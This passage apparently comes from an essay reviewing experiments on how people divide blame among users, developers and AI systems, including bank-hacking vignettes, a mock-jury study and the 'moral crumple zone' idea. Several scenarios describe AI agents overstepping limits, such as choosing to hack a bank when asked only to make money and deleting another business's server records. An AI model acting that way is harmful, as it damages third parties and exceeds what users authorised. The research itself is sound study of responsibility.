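In the low-agency version, people blamed Henry more, although the AI did the hacking. Earlier research in which both agents were human had generally found that people see the one who carries out the act as the main cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that their participants thought the AI had little freedom to depart from its instructions.

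In the version in the last row, Henry asked for nothing, yet people blamed him as much as when he had told the AI to make money. Perhaps they suspected him of something the story didn't mention, or were reluctant to give zero to anyone they had been asked to rate. Either way, the differences between versions are more informative than the scores.

In the third study, with 160 new participants, Henry and the AI swapped roles. When the AI told Henry to hack the bank and he did, he received 87 points of blame and the AI 57. When it told him only to make money quickly and he chose hacking, he received 94 and the AI 26. An AI that made the same choice in the second study had received 74. In every role that Carro and Lagnado compared, people blamed a human at least 20 points more than an AI that did the same thing.

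### Adding the developer

The fourth study, again with about 160 people, added a developer to the scenario. In the low-agency version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the medium-agency version, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and Henry went grocery shopping while it worked.

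| Mean blame | Developer ignored its test results, and Henry ordered the hack | Developer tested too little, and Henry only asked for money |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AI | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Henry | 87.5 | 36.4 |

People blamed the developer about equally in both versions, though most philosophers would say that knowingly releasing a dangerous system is worse than carelessly failing to test it. The study can't show that people ignore this difference between recklessness and negligence, because the user, Henry, also behaved differently in the two versions, and his criminal conduct may have drawn some blame away from the reckless developer. People still blamed the developer despite the pressure of competition, but we don't know whether competition reduced the blame, because nobody read the same story without the competitors.

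Adding the developer lowered Henry's blame in the medium-agency version from 49.7 to 36.4, while the AI's score did not change significantly. Carro and Lagnado infer that adding a human to the story affects only how people judge the other humans. The evidence for this is weak, because the drop in Henry's score only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance and was not reliably larger than the drop in the AI's. The new story also left out Henry's political campaign. He scored 45 in the first study, which left it out too, so the developer may have lowered his blame by about 9 points instead of 13.

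The fifth study produced a larger drop without adding any humans. It described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Henry's blame in the medium-agency version fell to 28, though he had given the same instruction as before. Participants could have given everyone 100, so they did not have to take blame away from Henry. They seem to have divided responsibility like the pie in Zimmerman's remark, but only partly, since the three scores in the medium-agency version of the fourth study add up to 187.

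Carro and Lagnado say their results conflict with the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still blamed humans even when the AI chose the crime. But the results are consistent with Matthias's argument, since people may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The developer in these stories was also clearly at fault. A better test would measure whether people still blame a developer and a user who both took every reasonable care.

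### When jurors can't blame the AI

Carro and Lagnado's participants could blame the AI as much as they liked, but a real jury can't. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, investigated what jurors might do with that blame. In this experiment, published in November, 199 Americans each judged two of four invented lawsuits over a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping:** a fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and a scammer uses a recording to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
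- **Weight-loss plan:** a man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, ignores its warning to see a doctor, and is hospitalised after also taking a friend's advice to fast.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.
- **Data loss:** a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website, and it deletes another business's records from the server they share.

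The participants first learned a simple legal test of fault. Then they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Participants were much more likely to do this when the AI had directly caused the damage. About 40% of the answers in the leaked manuscript case gave the AI some fault, compared with 10% in the weight-loss plan case.

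In the second phase, the participants learned that the AI could not legally be at fault and divided the 100% again among the other three parties. Three participants had given identical answers about the manuscript, but their later answers differed.

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
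| Juror B, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A gave the AI's whole share to the company. Juror B divided it among the other three in proportion to their original shares, so each share grew a little. Juror C reduced the company's share and more than doubled the author's. If a court simply subtracts the victim's share from the damages, the author could recover $90,000 under A's verdict but only $75,000 under C's.

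Nguyen and colleagues call this movement of blame to the user or the victim "blame leakage". How common it is depends on what they compare the new answers with. If the company ought to take on all of the AI's fault, both B and C show leakage, as do 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI (71 of 97). If it is acceptable to keep the old proportions, only C does, and the figure is 27% (26 of 95, leaving out two answers that had put all the fault on the AI). The figures differ so much because they rest on different moral assumptions about whether a company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for a worker, a question the experiment can't settle.

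The lower figure is more informative because those jurors did more than make the numbers add up again. But some may just have reconsidered the case, and Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that judged the same lawsuit twice with the AI still on the list.

The percentages also had to total 100, so removing the AI forced somebody else's share to rise, whereas moral blame has no fixed total. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what juries may do than about what people think each party morally deserves.

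In the third phase, participants saw how their percentages would turn into money. Some American states give victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault, so a victim who is 49% at fault would get $51,000 here and one who is 50% at fault would get nothing. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get round such thresholds, and few did. Of the 258 answers from jurors who had learned about a threshold, ten moved across it, compared with three of 131 from jurors who hadn't. One juror lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and repeated almost the same explanation. Nguyen and colleagues see the small number of such changes as a reason to adopt joint and several liability for careless deployers and users of generative AI, though they accept that this rule wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim.

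### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. The operators made serious mistakes, but their control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight from Brazil, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control, killing all 228 people on board. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the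 sensors. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had switched off the vehicle's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the backup driver might face charges.

Kroll and colleagues see the same pattern when a nurse fails to catch a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation and people blame her because checking its recommendations has become her job.

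Elish thinks only some automated systems create a moral crumple zone. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine usually couldn't tell that it had malfunctioned, and the facts came out only after months of investigation. The press blamed the computer. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form just after a highly publicised accident, especially when an operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. The maintainer in the hospital case would be in that position. Reporters could find the public record of the approval within hours, but investigators took months to learn how Mythos 5 had reasoned about its target.

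In the fourth study, the developer said that users should supervise the AI continuously, but Henry went shopping instead. People still blamed him far less than they blamed the developer or the AI, so he was not a crumple zone. One reason may be that they read about the developer's poor testing in the same story. People who read the first reports of a real accident often don't learn about the designers' mistakes until later.

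Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found something closer to what Elish describes. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member lending team at a bank that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without learning which member was at fault. They held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined being that human member. The difference seemed to arise because they thought the AI had less autonomy. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, which leaves more room for chance findings, although the effect appeared in all four studies.

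These people may not have been unfair. Someone who works with an AI system may have a duty to check its work that she wouldn't have towards an equally senior colleague. Holding her more responsible could be right if the bank gave her twenty minutes for each application, but if it gave her twenty seconds, she would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors she had little chance to catch.

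Years earlier, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) had found a similar pattern with cars. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, they asked people about cars that had killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that driver about equally whether it was the human or the machine. When both had, people blamed the machine less. Its blame rating was about 60 when a human backup failed to correct its mistake, but 76 when it had been driving alone. Awad and colleagues warned that the public might under-react to faults in partly automated cars. However, they had averaged the ratings for the car with those for its manufacturer. Blaming the car less may be correct, since a car probably can't deserve blame, but the manufacturer has the same duty to build safe cars whether or not a human shares the driving.

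Later results on cars were mixed, and Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed the automated system more than the human. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Lima and colleagues found in 2023 that people held both developers and users responsible for harm from machines but expected developers to pay more.

### A concept or a bias?

On one reading, these experiments help to show what responsibility is. Our concept of it comes from ordinary life, so a philosophical theory that contradicted nearly everyone's considered judgements would need a very good reason. Many of the results fit the usual theories. Henry's blame fell by 37 points when he no longer chose the crime, as we would expect from the control and knowledge conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also compared parties who had both contributed to a harm by accident. When a juror thought one party had a greater duty or ability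 to prevent the harm, that party received at least as much fault as the other in 84% of comparisons. Jurors agreed much less about amounts. When they judged two parties to have the same duties and abilities, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time.

On the other reading, the experiments reveal mistakes that courts and companies should correct, and Henry's blame shouldn't depend on how many components the AI has. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, found another likely mistake. In their experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone, and an AI assistant left them with six, four, two or one of the possible actions in each emergency. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, yet people with only one option felt less responsible for it than those with several. Ratings of the developer were much the same across the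 groups.

The people with several options didn't know that their choice had no effect, so their feelings are understandable. But they overestimated their control, which a company could exploit. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to offer supervisors fake choices. A supervisor who had picked one of two buttons that did nothing might then accept blame that belonged to the company.

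The role swap is harder to classify. People may be too lenient towards machines, or they may rightly think that an AI is less of a moral agent than Henry. Philosophers who think AI systems can't deserve any blame would say that a score of 74 is far too harsh. Faas and colleagues similarly conclude that their participants treated the AI as a moral agent, which conflicts with most philosophical theories.

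But when people say they blame an AI, they may mean only that it went wrong, much as Hart's captain blamed the storms. Nguyen and colleagues asked their jurors how far AI systems can plan, control themselves and feel pain or pleasure. The jurors' answers had little to do with how much fault they had assigned to the AI, which would be surprising if they had blamed it for having a guilty mind.

Researchers could test whether a judgement reflects people's concept of responsibility or a bias by showing them both versions of a story and seeing whether they change their minds. Each of Carro and Lagnado's participants read only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. If they had read both, they might have agreed that splitting the AI into parts makes no difference to Henry's guilt, but still insisted that a human hacker deserves more blame than an AI. The effect of splitting the AI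 would then look like a bias, and the extra blame for the human hacker would look like part of their concept of responsibility. This test isn't perfect, because people can reflect carefully and keep their prejudices. Strawson's followers can also point out that rating blame on a scale is a small part of how we hold each other responsible, which includes listening to excuses, arguing about them and sometimes forgiving people.

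The samples and scenarios limit what anyone can conclude from these results. Nguyen and colleagues accepted only American residents with a university degree who had already taken part in at least 100 online studies, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey gave up. Carro and Lagnado used the same bank and the same character, Henry, in all five studies, so a peculiarity of that story could have affected all of them. People elsewhere, or people who work with AI agents every day, might judge differently.

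Short stories also remove much of what makes real cases difficult. Carro and Lagnado's story opens with what "investigations confirmed", so participants never have to decide whether to believe the developer. Real jurors hear each side dispute the facts and must persuade one another before they reach a verdict. Participants who rate Henry work alone at a computer, and nobody asks them why he got 49 for mentioning his political campaign.
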